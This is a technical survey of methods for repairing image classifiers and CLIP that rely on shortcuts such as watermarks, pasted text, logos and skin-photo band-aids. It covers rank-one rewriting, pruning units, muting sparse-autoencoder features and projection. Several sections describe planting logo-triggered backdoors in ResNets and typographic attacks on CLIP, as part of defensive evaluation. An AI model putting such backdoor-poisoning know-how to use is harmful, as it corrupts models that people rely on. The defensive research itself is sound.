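The double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. For a single key, this is the length of the attribution vector times the length of the detector. Suppose the output differs by 0.8, and two layers have attributions $(0.5,\,0.3)$ and $(2.0,\,-1.2)$. Each pair adds up to 0.8, but their lengths are about 0.58 and 2.33. If the detectors are equally long, the second layer gets the higher score because its contributions are large, even though they have opposite signs.

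Yang and colleagues present the score as a proxy for how much a small edit to the layer would narrow the gap between the two outputs. But the score also depends on the scale of the layer's activations, which is irrelevant. If we multiplied a layer's inputs by ten and divided its weights by ten, the network would behave exactly as before, but the layer's score would fall to a tenth.

The score did work fairly well when they tested it. They edited every candidate layer in twelve networks, ranked the results, and checked whether the layer with the highest score was really the best one to edit:

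| Network | Networks tested | Candidate layers | Best layer ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 | 8 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-34 | 5 | 16 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2 | 12 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The 50% for EfficientNet-B4 means one network out of two, which is weak evidence about that design. Overall, the score picked the best layer in nine of twelve networks, while a random choice would usually pick it in one or none. The test is still small, and most of its cues were the same two logos.

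### Editing in rounds

An edit to one layer changes what all later layers receive, so the best layer to edit next may be a different one. Yang and colleagues therefore choose again after each edit:

1. Measure the gap between the network's outputs for the clean and the marked image.
2. Score all the layers and pick the highest.
3. Apply a rank-one edit to that layer for a fixed number of training steps.
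4. Measure the new gap, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary labelled images.
5. If the loss is within a set budget, keep the edit and go back to step 2. Otherwise discard it and return the last version that passed.

The loop also stops once the gap is small enough. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues call this dynamic rectifying and compare it with a static version that edits only the final layer. *Dynamic Model Editing for Efficient Correction*, an earlier version of their paper, reports that the loop usually takes fewer rounds than there are layers.

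Step 4 needs labelled images. In the results below, "one cleaned image" refers only to the pairs that define the edit and excludes the images used to decide when to stop the loop.

### Planted logos

For the backdoor tests, they trained ResNet-18 networks on images with a half-transparent logo. They stamped it on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 0.1% of the ImageNet ones, and relabelled these as the first class. They used a Firefox logo in the main experiments and a Phoenix logo in the supplement. These are the Phoenix results, in which the attack success rate should fall and the accuracy should stay where it was:

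| | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored network | 94.01% | 99.79% | 68.95% | 78.24% |
| Fine-tuned, 1 cleaned image | 91.59% | 69.07% | 65.45% | 77.45% |
| Fine-tuned, 20 cleaned images | 92.85% | 9.70% | 68.63% | 20.23% |
| Final layer rewritten, 1 image | 93.32% | 4.49% | 66.06% | 15.24% |
| Dynamic rewriting, 1 image | 93.37% | 0.65% | 66.74% | 6.15% |
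| Dynamic rewriting, 20 images | 93.55% | 0.16% | 68.86% | 1.73% |

Editing the model with one cleaned image disables most of the backdoor and lowers accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy drops by 2.2 percentage points, but using 20 images almost eliminates the drop.

The Firefox logo gave similar results. With one cleaned image, the attack success rate fell from 99.94% to 1.34% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.24% to 1.61% on ImageNet. The dynamic loop always reduced the attack success rate more than the static edit did, but it lost more accuracy on ImageNet, ending at 66.77% compared with 67.87%. With 20 images each, a pruning-based backdoor defence left 12% to 14% of the attacks working, and the two methods by Anders and colleagues left 6% to 9%.

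Yang and colleagues tested fine-tuning by retraining only the last convolutional layer, at one fixed learning rate, on at most 20 images. Its poor results in the table therefore support rewriting over fine-tuning only when images are very scarce, as does the comparison by Santurkar and colleagues.

They also tested whether an edit made from one version of the trigger works on others. They trained a network on triggers of four strengths, from 30% visible to fully opaque, and edited it with a single image at 50%. The attack success rate fell from above 95% to 5.2% at that strength, and to between 6.8% and 7.9% at the others. They trained another network on the trigger in several positions. After an edit with the trigger in the bottom right corner, the rate was 6.4% there and about 9% in the other positions.

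The result for position is expected, since a convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere in the picture. Both networks had also learned every version of the trigger during training. A watermark that appears later in another script or colour would be a harder test.

### Logos that go with the right label

The spurious-correlation test is closer to the carton problem. Yang and colleagues added a logo to 50% of the first class's training images in CIFAR-10, and 60% in ImageNet, without changing the labels. They compared accuracy on this class with and without the logo. A classifier that ignores the logo should be equally accurate in both cases.

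With the Firefox logo on CIFAR-10, the gap was 5.58 points before editing (94.42% without the logo and 100% with it). Dynamic rewriting cut it to 1.86 points with one cleaned image and 0.12 with 20. On ImageNet, it cut the gap from 10.41 points to 4.17 and 2.08, respectively. Fine-tuning on 20 images widened the gap on CIFAR-10 and left it unchanged on ImageNet.

The ImageNet figures rest on very few images. If they come from the validation set, which has 50 images per class, the gap shrank from about five images to about one.

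The gap can also be small when accuracy on one class is very low. Projection by the method of Anders and colleagues narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap to 0.23 points, but accuracy on the class fell from 94% to 17%. Overall accuracy showed little of this loss, dropping by less than six points.

A larger omission is that these figures don't measure how often the logo makes the network call a lizard a tench, because they all come from either the stamped class or ordinary test images. This is the kind of error that made the carton watermark a problem. The backdoor tests do measure it, but for a cue that the attacker made much stronger.

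One row of the supplement's results for the Phoenix logo contains a mistake. After an edit with one cleaned image on ImageNet, the table gives the stamped class an accuracy of 93.35% without the logo and 86.42% with it, but prints the difference as +6.93 instead of −6.93. The two accuracies may be in the wrong columns, in which case the logo still raises the class's accuracy by 6.93 points, down from 18.75. If they are in the right columns, the edit raised the class's clean accuracy by 16 points and made the logo lower its accuracy, which seems less likely. Either way, the gap is far above Yang and colleagues' target of one point. The other differences in the table have the right sign.

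### How much accuracy the edits may cost

The loop's accuracy budget was 3 percentage points for backdoors, 5 for skin photographs and 7 for spurious correlations. Santurkar and colleagues allowed 0.25.

The actual losses were smaller. Dynamic rewriting with one cleaned image lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3 points in the four ImageNet experiments, still at least six times the limit that Santurkar and colleagues used. With 20 images, the loss was at most 0.21 points in three of the experiments and 1.54 in the other. Yang and colleagues report class accuracy only for the stamped class, so we can't tell whether the losses were spread across many classes or concentrated in a few.

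The edit reduced feature leakage with almost no loss of accuracy, but didn't eliminate it. In the test dataset, BlockMNIST, each handwritten digit has an empty patch above or below it. Editing with one cleaned image lowered the leakage score by about a third, from 3.597 to 2.417, while accuracy fell from 99.17% to 99.03%. The patch isn't a shortcut in the usual sense, because it appears with every digit and doesn't help predict which digit it is.

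### Band-aids and birds

Only the test on ISIC skin-lesion photographs uses an artifact that nobody added on purpose. Yang and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B4 to separate benign from malignant lesions. Like the network that Linhardt and colleagues trained, it had learned to treat coloured patches in the photographs as a sign of a benign lesion.

No clean versions of these photographs existed, so the researchers made ten by hand, covering each patch with skin copied from elsewhere in the picture. This is manageable for ten photographs, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge in the earlier version of the paper that their method depends on identifying the fault first and on having both marked and cleaned images.

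| | Overall accuracy | Without patch | With patch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuned, 10 images | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuned, 20 images | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| Retraining method of Anders and colleagues, 20 images | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 |
| Final layer rewritten, 10 images | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
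| Dynamic rewriting, 10 images | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

Dynamic rewriting almost closed the gap without lowering overall accuracy. As a successful repair should, it reduced accuracy on the photographs with patches to nearly the level of the others. The network still recognises only 61% of the unmarked benign lesions, since removing a shortcut doesn't teach it any new features of skin.

The table's accuracies are all multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit test sets of 200 images. If so, the reduction from 26 to 1.5 points is about 49 images and is unlikely to be chance, but the static and dynamic edits differ by only six images, which could be chance. The table also omits the most dangerous error, in which the network classifies a malignant lesion as benign because of a patch beside it. Measuring this would have required pasting patches onto photographs of malignant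 lesions.

For Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-34 and ten cleaned images, and compared rewriting with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), the worst-group training method of Sagawa and colleagues. The published figures for group DRO are much better than theirs:

| Source and network | Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, ResNet-34 | Ordinary training | 62.9% |
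| | Group DRO | 63.6% |
| | Fine-tuned, 10 images | 63.1% |
| | Final layer rewritten, 10 images | 66.8% |
| | Dynamic rewriting, 10 images | 69.2% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | 60.0–63.7% |
| | Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% |
| | Group DRO, stronger regularisation | 84.6–91.4% |

The two papers report similar results for ordinary training, so the smaller network probably doesn't explain the gap of at least 13 points between their group DRO results. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method depends heavily on regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training images perfectly. Without it, the error on every training group is close to zero and the method has little left to correct. Yang and colleagues don't report the settings of their group DRO run, and poor tuning seems the most likely reason for its low score.

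Rewriting raised worst-group accuracy by about six points. It did better than a weak version of group DRO but fell well short of the published version. It also used far less information, since group DRO needs a background label for every training image. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they cleaned a bird photograph, where the cue fills the whole image except the bird.

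## How are units that respond to watermarks or text found and pruned?

Pruning is blunter than rewriting because it removes whole units instead of changing how a layer handles one pattern. Most of the work is finding the right units, since a layer can have thousands and none are labeled by what they respond to. Bau and colleagues found the relevant units by marking the text in generated images of churches by hand. Finding them in a classifier is easier if the editor can paste the mark onto ordinary pictures.

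### Scoring a unit by AUC

Run the same pictures through the network twice, once clean and once with the mark, and note the unit's activation each time. The question is how well the activation alone separates the two sets. The usual measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". To calculate it, compare every marked image with every clean one and count how often the marked image has the higher activation:

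$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{comparisons the marked image wins} + \tfrac12\,\text{ties}}{\text{number of marked images}\times\text{number of clean images}}$$

The name comes from another way to compute the same number. As a threshold moves across the range of activations, one plots the share of marked images above it against the share of clean images above it, then measures the area under the curve.

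Suppose four pictures give a unit these activations:

| Picture | Without the mark | With the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Kettle | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Boat | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Bamboo fence | 0.9 | 1.5 |

There are 4 × 4 = 16 comparisons between a marked and a clean picture. The marked boat and the marked fence each activate the unit more than all four clean pictures do, which gives eight correct rankings. The marked dog and the marked kettle each activate it more than every clean picture except the fence, which gives six more. The AUC is 14/16 = 0.875. Both incorrect rankings involve the clean fence, whose dark bars activate the unit without any writing.

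A unit with an AUC of 1 separates the two sets perfectly, and one with an AUC of 0.5 does no better than chance. An AUC near 0 is also informative, because the unit is consistently less active when the mark appears. Bykov and colleagues therefore score each unit by the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC, which they call its differentiability.

AUC depends only on the order of the activations. A unit that always moves from 0.01 to 0.02 when the mark appears has an AUC of 1, though it may hardly affect any class. A unit with activations of 1, 3, 5 and 7 on four clean pictures and 2, 4, 6 and 8 on their marked copies has an AUC of only 10/16 = 0.625, even though the mark raised its activation every time. A high AUC therefore shows that a unit detects the mark well, but whether the classifier relies on that unit depends on the weights that follow it. Zeroing the unit and measuring accuracy on marked images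 tests this directly.

### Chinese characters in twenty networks

Bykov and colleagues stamped seven random characters at a random position on each of their 998 ImageNet pictures. They made four marked sets, one each for Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and one for digits, drawing the letters from the 20 most common in each script. They then scored units in 20 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to recent transformers. They also scored each class output as a unit.

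The class outputs that responded most to Chinese characters scored much higher than those that responded most to the other three kinds of writing, and they belonged to classes that have nothing to do with text. Nearly every network had some class outputs that were sensitive to Chinese characters, and GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 of 1,000. A watermark doesn't necessarily push pictures into all 285 classes, because differentiability counts falls in a class's output as well as rises, and Bykov and colleagues found classes whose outputs fall when the characters appear.

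DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had at least several units with a differentiability above 0.95 in the layer just before the output. Many people reuse this layer by taking a network trained on ImageNet, keeping its weights fixed, and training only a new last layer for their own task. If the reused units detect watermarks, the new classes can come to respond to watermarks too.

Bykov and colleagues propose leaving those units out. They ranked the roughly 2,200 units of DenseNet-161's last hidden layer by their response to Chinese characters, removed the most sensitive ones, and trained a new last layer on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes. Leaving out 0.5% of the units, about eleven, considerably reduced the new classes' response to the characters. Leaving out as many as 10%, about 220 units, had no significant effect on accuracy.

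In this experiment, the last layer was trained after the units were removed. Its weights could draw on whatever units remained, so losing useful information did little harm if other units also carried it. In a finished classifier, the weights stay fixed, and each class loses the contribution of the pruned units. The experiment therefore gives no estimate of how much harm pruning 10% of the units in an existing network would do. It also measured how well the class scores separated marked from clean pictures, not how many errors a watermark causes.

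### Muting features instead of units

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues leave the last layer of a trained classifier unchanged. They first translate the representation into a longer list of features, hoping each feature stands for one thing. They do this rather than zero the network's own units because a single unit often responds to both the shortcut and the object.

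The translator is a sparse autoencoder, a small network with two layers. The first layer turns a representation $x$ into a list of features $h$, usually a longer one than $x$. The second layer rebuilds $x$ by adding up one fixed direction $n_j$ per feature:

$$\hat x = h_1n_1 + h_2n_2 + h_3n_3 + \dots + b$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |h_j|$$

The first term rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns, without labels, to represent each image with few features.

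Suppose a layer has two units, and a watermarked box gives the representation $(2,\,1)$. The autoencoder has learned a feature for cardboard with direction $(1,\,0)$ and one for strokes with direction $(0.6,\,0.8)$. It describes the box as 1.25 of each:

$$1.25\times(1,\,0) + 1.25\times(0.6,\,0.8) = (2,\,1)$$

Muting the stroke feature leaves $(1.25,\,0)$, which comes entirely from the cardboard. Zeroing the second unit instead would leave $(2,\,0)$, with 0.75 of the first unit's activation still coming from the strokes. Zeroing the first unit would remove the evidence of cardboard.

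Ahsan and colleagues use images labeled for whether they contain the shortcut. They calculate the correlation between each feature's activation and this label, and mute the 1% of features with the highest correlation. The autoencoder then rebuilds the representation, which goes to the original last layer.

They tested this on Waterbirds and on a version of the ISIC skin photographs in which 50% of the benign lesions and 0.5% of the malignant ones have a coloured band-aid. The worst group here is malignant lesions with a band-aid, the dangerous case that Yang and colleagues left out of their table. For comparison they retrained the last layer on the same labelled images, balanced across the four groups, a method called deep feature reweighting. These are the worst-group accuracies:

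| | Original | Features muted, 25 images per group | Features muted, 200 per group | Last layer retrained, 25 per group | Last layer retrained, 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 74.8% | 20.6% | 73.0% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 58.9% | 47.0% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 83.6% | 78.4% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 50.3% | 58.4% | 57.0% |

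Muting works well with ResNet-50 and needs few labelled images. With 25 images per group, it raised average accuracy over the four groups from 71.6% to 83.0% on ISIC and from 82.7% to 90.8% on Waterbirds. AlexNet gained less on ISIC and more on Waterbirds (21 to 30 points), but on Waterbirds it started much lower and still ended far below ResNet-50. Retraining AlexNet's last layer did better there at both sample sizes, and training on equal numbers from each group reached 72.1% with 200 images per group. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that muting depends on whether particular features clearly encode the shortcut, as they seem to in ResNet-50 on ISIC. Each group had only 100 test images, so differences of a few points mean little.

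The method also worked with labels from only one class. Using 25 benign lesions with band-aids and 25 without, it reached 74.3% with ResNet-50 on ISIC. This is useful for natural artifacts because examples of the missing combination, here malignant lesions with band-aids, are often very rare.

With ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, accuracy rose sharply as they muted the first few features and then stayed level until they had muted over 70%. They present this as a convenience, since nobody has to tune the percentage. It also means the test shows little about how narrow the edit is. Telling two kinds of bird apart may need only a few features, so most of the others can be muted without lowering accuracy. A classifier with 1,000 classes would probably lose accuracy sooner.

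### Text features in CLIP

CLIP learned from images and their captions, which often repeat words that appear in the picture. A text detector is therefore useful during training, and anyone editing the model needs to know whether the detector can be removed afterwards.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used a method that traces the similarity of two images back to the regions responsible. They found that CLIP represented two garbage trucks as similar largely because of a logo in the lower left corner of both photographs. They then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's representations to distinguish ImageNet's eight kinds of truck. Its score fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every test image. Classifiers built on two networks trained on images without captions lost at most 0.3 points.

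Kauffmann and colleagues removed the channels in an early layer of CLIP that respond most to text. Accuracy was then 85.2% on the original images and 85.0% on those with the logo. The researchers say they did not change how they trained the truck classifier, which suggests that it learned from the pruned representations, as in the Caltech-256 experiment. Classifying eight kinds of truck is a mild test of side effects, since text helps to identify few of them.

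They were more worried about a medical case, a COVID-19 classifier built on a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. It scored 88.6% overall but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative chest X-rays (40%) from one of its two sources. The similarities between positive cases came from annotations printed on the scans. Their results don't include a pruned version of this model.

A sparse autoencoder can also find features that respond to text. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained one that turns a 768-number representation from CLIP into 49,152 features. They compared each feature's average activation on ImageNet pictures with and without a pasted word, and selected those whose average rose by more than a set amount when the word was added. They also included any feature whose direction was similar to that of a selected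 one. They set the resulting 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero.

Accuracy on three sets of typographic attacks rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. An existing defence, which learns an extra token to put before each class name and leaves the image network unchanged, did about as well, with 73%, 66% and 83%. Because the two methods change different halves of CLIP, the researchers could combine them, which raised accuracy on the third set to 88%.

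### Attention heads that pick up text

Most current versions of CLIP process images with a vision transformer, which has no convolutional channels in the usual sense. It cuts the image into square patches and gives each patch its own vector. The final value of an extra vector, the class token, becomes the representation of the whole image. In each layer, every attention head assigns the patches and the class token weights that add up to one, and copies a weighted mixture of their contents into the class token. A head is larger than the units discussed so far, but one can score and remove it in the same way.

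In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first looked for where information about written text enters the class token. They pasted class names onto pictures and trained a simple classifier on the class token at each layer to recognise the pasted name. Its accuracy was poor in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network, and exceeded 99% at the end. Information about the object itself built up gradually. The abrupt rise began only after layers with certain attention heads, which they went on to identify.

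They pasted text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little. For each head, they calculated what share of its attention to the patches fell on the text. Most heads showed no preference, while a few scored far above the rest. They then removed heads one at a time:

1. Take the head with the highest remaining score and set its contribution to the class token to zero.
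2. If accuracy on pictures with pasted words doesn't improve, put the head back and go on to the next.
3. If accuracy on clean pictures is now at least one percentage point below the original, put the head back and stop.
4. Otherwise leave the head out and repeat. Stop after ten useless heads in a row.

This needs labelled pictures, but no training. They ran it on five sizes of CLIP, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last two columns show accuracy at recognising a photographed word from a short list of candidates:

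| Size of CLIP | Heads removed | Pasted words, before | Pasted words, after | Text blurred instead | Clean, before | Clean, after | Reading words, before | Reading words, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% | 55.5% | 25.0% |
| L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% | 63.5% | 51.3% |
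| G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% | 65.1% | 51.4% |
| bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% | 74.8% | 54.5% |

Removing 5% to 10% of the heads recovers roughly 17 to 22 points of accuracy, and the gains extend to marks that were not used to choose the heads. On three test sets of objects with written notes attached, like the teapot with its "iPod" note, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. The largest loss on clean pictures was 1.7 points, when one model classified types of aircraft.

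The middle column shows what happened when Hufe and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and instead ran an ordinary text detector on each picture, blurring any text it found. Blurring did better than removing heads at every model size, by almost 11 points for model G, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original. The detector has to run on every new image, whereas removing heads adds no computation after the edit. Typed words pasted onto photographs are also about the easiest text to detect. Still, on this evidence, anyone who wants protection from pasted words and can run the detector on every image has little reason to edit the weights.

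The same edit helped a version of CLIP adapted to skin lesions. Adding a misleading word to a set of melanoma images cut accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy recovered only partly on three other sets of skin images. On ISIC 2019, for example, it fell from 77.8% to 55.2% and then rose to 70.9%.

In the smallest model, the total attention that the head with the highest text score gave to image patches varied across clean ImageNet pictures, with one cluster of high values. Hufe and colleagues found that pictures in that cluster contained incidental text, such as watermarks and copyright tags. As a detector of pasted words, this head's total attention had an AUC of 0.887. A classifier trained to detect pasted words reached 1.0, but it labeled many pictures with real writing as text-free because it had learned the look of the pasted words. A detector can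 therefore score perfectly on synthetic marks and still be poor at finding real ones, so an editor should check the top-ranked units on photographs with natural writing.

The edit also protects only the class token. Many chatbots that accept images use CLIP's patch vectors as well, and these still encode the text.

### Removing a head only when it fires

A head that picks up text does little on a picture without any, so there is no need to suppress it there. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, use this to reduce side effects. They measure the size $\varphi$ of each selected head's contribution to the class token, and its average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over clean pictures. On a new picture they suppress the head only if

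$$\frac{\varphi-\mu}{\sigma}>\theta$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold that they choose for each model.

They also find the heads differently. They train a variant of the sparse autoencoder with a separate encoder for each head, collect the pictures that activate each feature most, and use CLIP to measure how similar these pictures are. The pictures for a "Siamese cat" feature resemble one another, but those for a text feature share only the writing, so they score low. A head counts as a text head if its features' average score is unusually low for its layer. This step needs no class labels, though they used labelled pictures with added text to set $\theta$.

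The results below are averages over five sizes of CLIP under one protocol. The three test sets contain 1,000, about 170 and 110 pictures.

| | Clean | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Learned token before class names | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Heads chosen by attention to text | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by picture similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
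| The same heads, suppressed only when they fire | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The threshold avoids most of the loss in clean accuracy but gives up a few points of protection. It matters most for the largest model, where constant suppression lowered clean accuracy by about three points and conditional suppression by 0.4. The third row comes from rerunning the code that Hufe and colleagues released. They reported somewhat higher figures, so the newer method's lead is less certain than it appears in the table.

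Liu and colleagues tested their scoring method by suppressing each head individually, measuring how much accuracy this restored, and checking whether the similarity score ranked the heads in the same order. On clean scoring pictures, the rank correlation was 0.61 for one of the smaller models. When every scoring picture contained one of only five words, it dropped to 0.17, and for a larger model it dropped from 0.28 to zero. CLIP rates two pictures as similar if they show the same word, so a text feature's pictures no longer score as unrelated. This could be a problem for watermarks, since a stock-photo agency puts the same text on all of its pictures. Using a network trained without any text to measure similarity fixed the problem.

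They also replaced the words with scrambled letter shapes, using a second score that measures how much each feature depends on the patches with text. The head ranking hardly changed in the smaller model, with a correlation of 0.98, so the heads seem to respond to the look of writing, whether or not it means anything. In that model even a blank border gave a fairly good ranking, so some of its text heads probably respond to borders too, and removing them may affect more than text.

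### Do shortcuts sit in a few units?

All these methods assume that the cue occupies a small part of the network. This looks roughly right for text in CLIP, since removing 8 to 29 heads or 1% of the features was enough for large gains. The evidence for other cues is weaker.

*The Silent Majority* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for a small set of important channels in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. It ranked channels by the size of their weights, or by how strongly a group's error reacts to changes in them, and zeroed the top one, two or three in the whole network. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 points on the two large groups, birds on their usual background, and by up to 11.96 points on the two small groups. The 11.96-point change corresponds to 22 of the 184 training pictures of landbirds over water.

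They conclude that the network learns the common cases with all of its units and memorises the exceptions in a few. If they are right, pruning the few channels that store the exceptions would leave the shortcut in place and make the network worse at cases such as landbirds over water, which it now gets right in spite of the background.

One reason to doubt the conclusion is that the network classified only 47.8% of the landbirds over water correctly during training, so it had not memorised most of them. Another is that accuracy near 50% tends to change more than accuracy near 97% under any disturbance, because more of the pictures lie close to the boundary between the classes. You et al. also tried random weights and added noise instead of zeros, and accuracy on the small groups again changed most. But these variants disturbed the same selected channels, so they don't rule out closeness to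 the boundary as the explanation.

Further training improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 64.0% to 80.9%. Each round made a copy of the network with 0.01% of its channels zeroed, then trained the full network to produce representations similar to the copy's. The gain came from 20 such rounds and would not follow from zeroing the channels in a finished model. It was also sensitive to the settings, since stopping after ten rounds left worst-group accuracy at 55.0%, below the starting point.

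Joseph and colleagues also tried muting on Waterbirds, with much less success than on text. Zeroing CLIP's own units did not improve worst-group accuracy at any layer. Muting autoencoder features raised it from 22.4% to 24.6% at the best layer, and to 36.6% when they accepted losses of up to 4% in the other groups. Ahsan and colleagues gained 15 points or more on the same task, but they used networks fine-tuned on the birds and muted features in the last hidden layer.

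Joseph and colleagues suggest that a diffuse cue such as water or land may be easiest to separate in the early layers, before it mixes with other features. Their best layers for Waterbirds were early, but the differences between layers are too small to confirm this. A background also differs from a mark because representing water is useful for recognising birds in ways unrelated to the shortcut. The next section covers units that carry both shortcut and useful information.

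### When the text is real evidence

Removing text also makes the models worse at reading, as the reading columns in the table above show. The smallest CLIP lost 30 of its 55 points at recognising words, and the largest lost 20 of 75. Hufe and colleagues recommend the edited models only where the danger of manipulation outweighs the benefit of reading. An edited model is an easy choice for examining skin lesions, but would be a bad one for sorting book jackets, web pages, street signs or packaging.

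Losing the ability to read text barely lowers average clean accuracy. The removal procedure allows accuracy to drop by one point, so with 100 classes, a class that depends on writing could fail almost completely without exceeding the limit. A test on pictures whose labels depend on reading, like the word test that Hufe and colleagues added, reveals the loss.

Suppressing text heads only when they fire spares pictures without text, but it still suppresses text that belongs to the object. The title on a book jacket activates a text head just as a pasted word does. The most activating pictures for the text-head features that Liu and colleagues show include product labels, book typography and stock-photo watermarks, and the head is suppressed for all of them once its activation passes the threshold. Blurring detected text has the same weakness, because a text detector doesn't distinguish text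 that belongs to the object from text that doesn't.

The separate scores that Bykov and colleagues calculated for each script can help an editor remove only one kind of text. If Chinese watermarks are the problem, as with the cartons, but "book jacket" and "web site" depend on Latin letters, one would prune units with a high AUC for Chinese characters and an AUC near 0.5 for Latin ones, and keep units that respond to both. Bykov and colleagues ranked their units by the Chinese score alone, so it is unclear whether enough units meet both criteria.

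## What can be done when the same units also carry useful features?

Pruning a unit removes everything the unit does. In the two-unit layer of the last section, 1.25 of the first unit's activation on a watermarked box came from the cardboard and 0.75 came from the strokes. Halving that unit's activation halves both contributions, and no pruning strength can reduce one without reducing the other in the same proportion.

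This entanglement arises partly because a layer has to represent more features than it has units. Training can also encourage it. The watermark and the cardboard both raise the "carton" score, so a network can represent them alike, especially in its last layers, without performing worse in training.

Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, measured this on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds. They planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 by adding a green box to a third of the training pictures of one kind of bird and relabelling those pictures as another kind. They then estimated the direction in which adding the box moves the representation at the last convolutional layer. Even without the box, pictures of the second kind of bird lay far along this direction, so pruning the units that respond to the box would probably also remove evidence for that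 bird.

Something similar happened with skin photographs from ISIC 2019, some of which show a bright reflection of the lamp. Clean photographs with pale skin or white patches also lay far along the reflection direction, and a white patch may matter for the diagnosis.

### Removing a direction

Class Artifact Compensation, the method of Anders and colleagues, works on a direction in the representation instead of on single units. Its projective form needs no retraining:

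1. Collect images of one class that contain the artifact, and other images of the same class that don't.
2. Run them all through the network up to a chosen layer and record their representations.
3. Train a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two sets of points with a flat boundary. The vector at right angles to the boundary, scaled to length one, is the artifact direction $v$.
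4. Average the representations of the images without the artifact. Call this reference point $z$.
5. From now on, replace every representation $x$ at this layer with

$$h(x) = x - v\,v^T(x-z)$$

The product $v^T(x-z)$ measures how much further along $v$ the image lies than the average clean image. Subtracting that multiple of $v$ from $x$ moves every image to the same position along $v$ and leaves its position in directions perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. A mark that shifts representations only along $v$ then has no effect on later layers.

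The correction can be an extra step inside the network, but it can also disappear into the next layer's weights. If that layer calculates $Wx+b$, then feeding it $h(x)$ gives

$$W\,h(x)+b = \underbrace{\big(W-(Wv)v^T\big)}_{W'}\,x + \underbrace{b+(v^Tz)\,Wv}_{b'}$$

The repaired network has the same size and speed as the original. $W'$ differs from $W$ by a rank-one matrix, so projection has the same form as rewriting. Projection uses $v$ as its detector and $-Wv$ as its correction, whereas rewriting uses $C^{-1}$ to make its detector respond less to whatever is common in ordinary images.

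That difference matters when features overlap. Suppose the strokes of a watermark have the direction $v = (0.6,\,0.8)$ and plain cardboard gives $(1,\,0)$. Set the reference point to zero for now. The cardboard's component along $v$ is $0.6\times1+0.8\times0 = 0.6$, and removing it gives

$$(1,\,0)-0.6\times(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.64,\,-0.48)$$

The cardboard contains no strokes, yet its activation in the first unit has fallen by 36%. The second unit, which was inactive, now has a negative value. If the layer replaces negative totals with zero, the later weights never received a negative value from it during training.

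With the reference point, the formula leaves the average clean image, $z = (1,\,0)$, unchanged. The reference point doesn't help images that differ from the average, because the formula projects the difference. A picture with twice as much cardboard, $(2,\,0)$, becomes $(1.64,\,-0.48)$, and one with no cardboard, $(0,\,0)$, becomes $(0.36,\,0.48)$. If the "carton" score is the first activation plus half the second, the two pictures' scores change from 2 and 0 to 1.40 and 0.60, which shrinks the gap between them by 60%.

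Anders and colleagues state that none of this happens if all other concepts lie in directions at right angles to $v$, so that clean images don't vary along it. They call this a strong assumption.

### Detecting a mark and subtracting it

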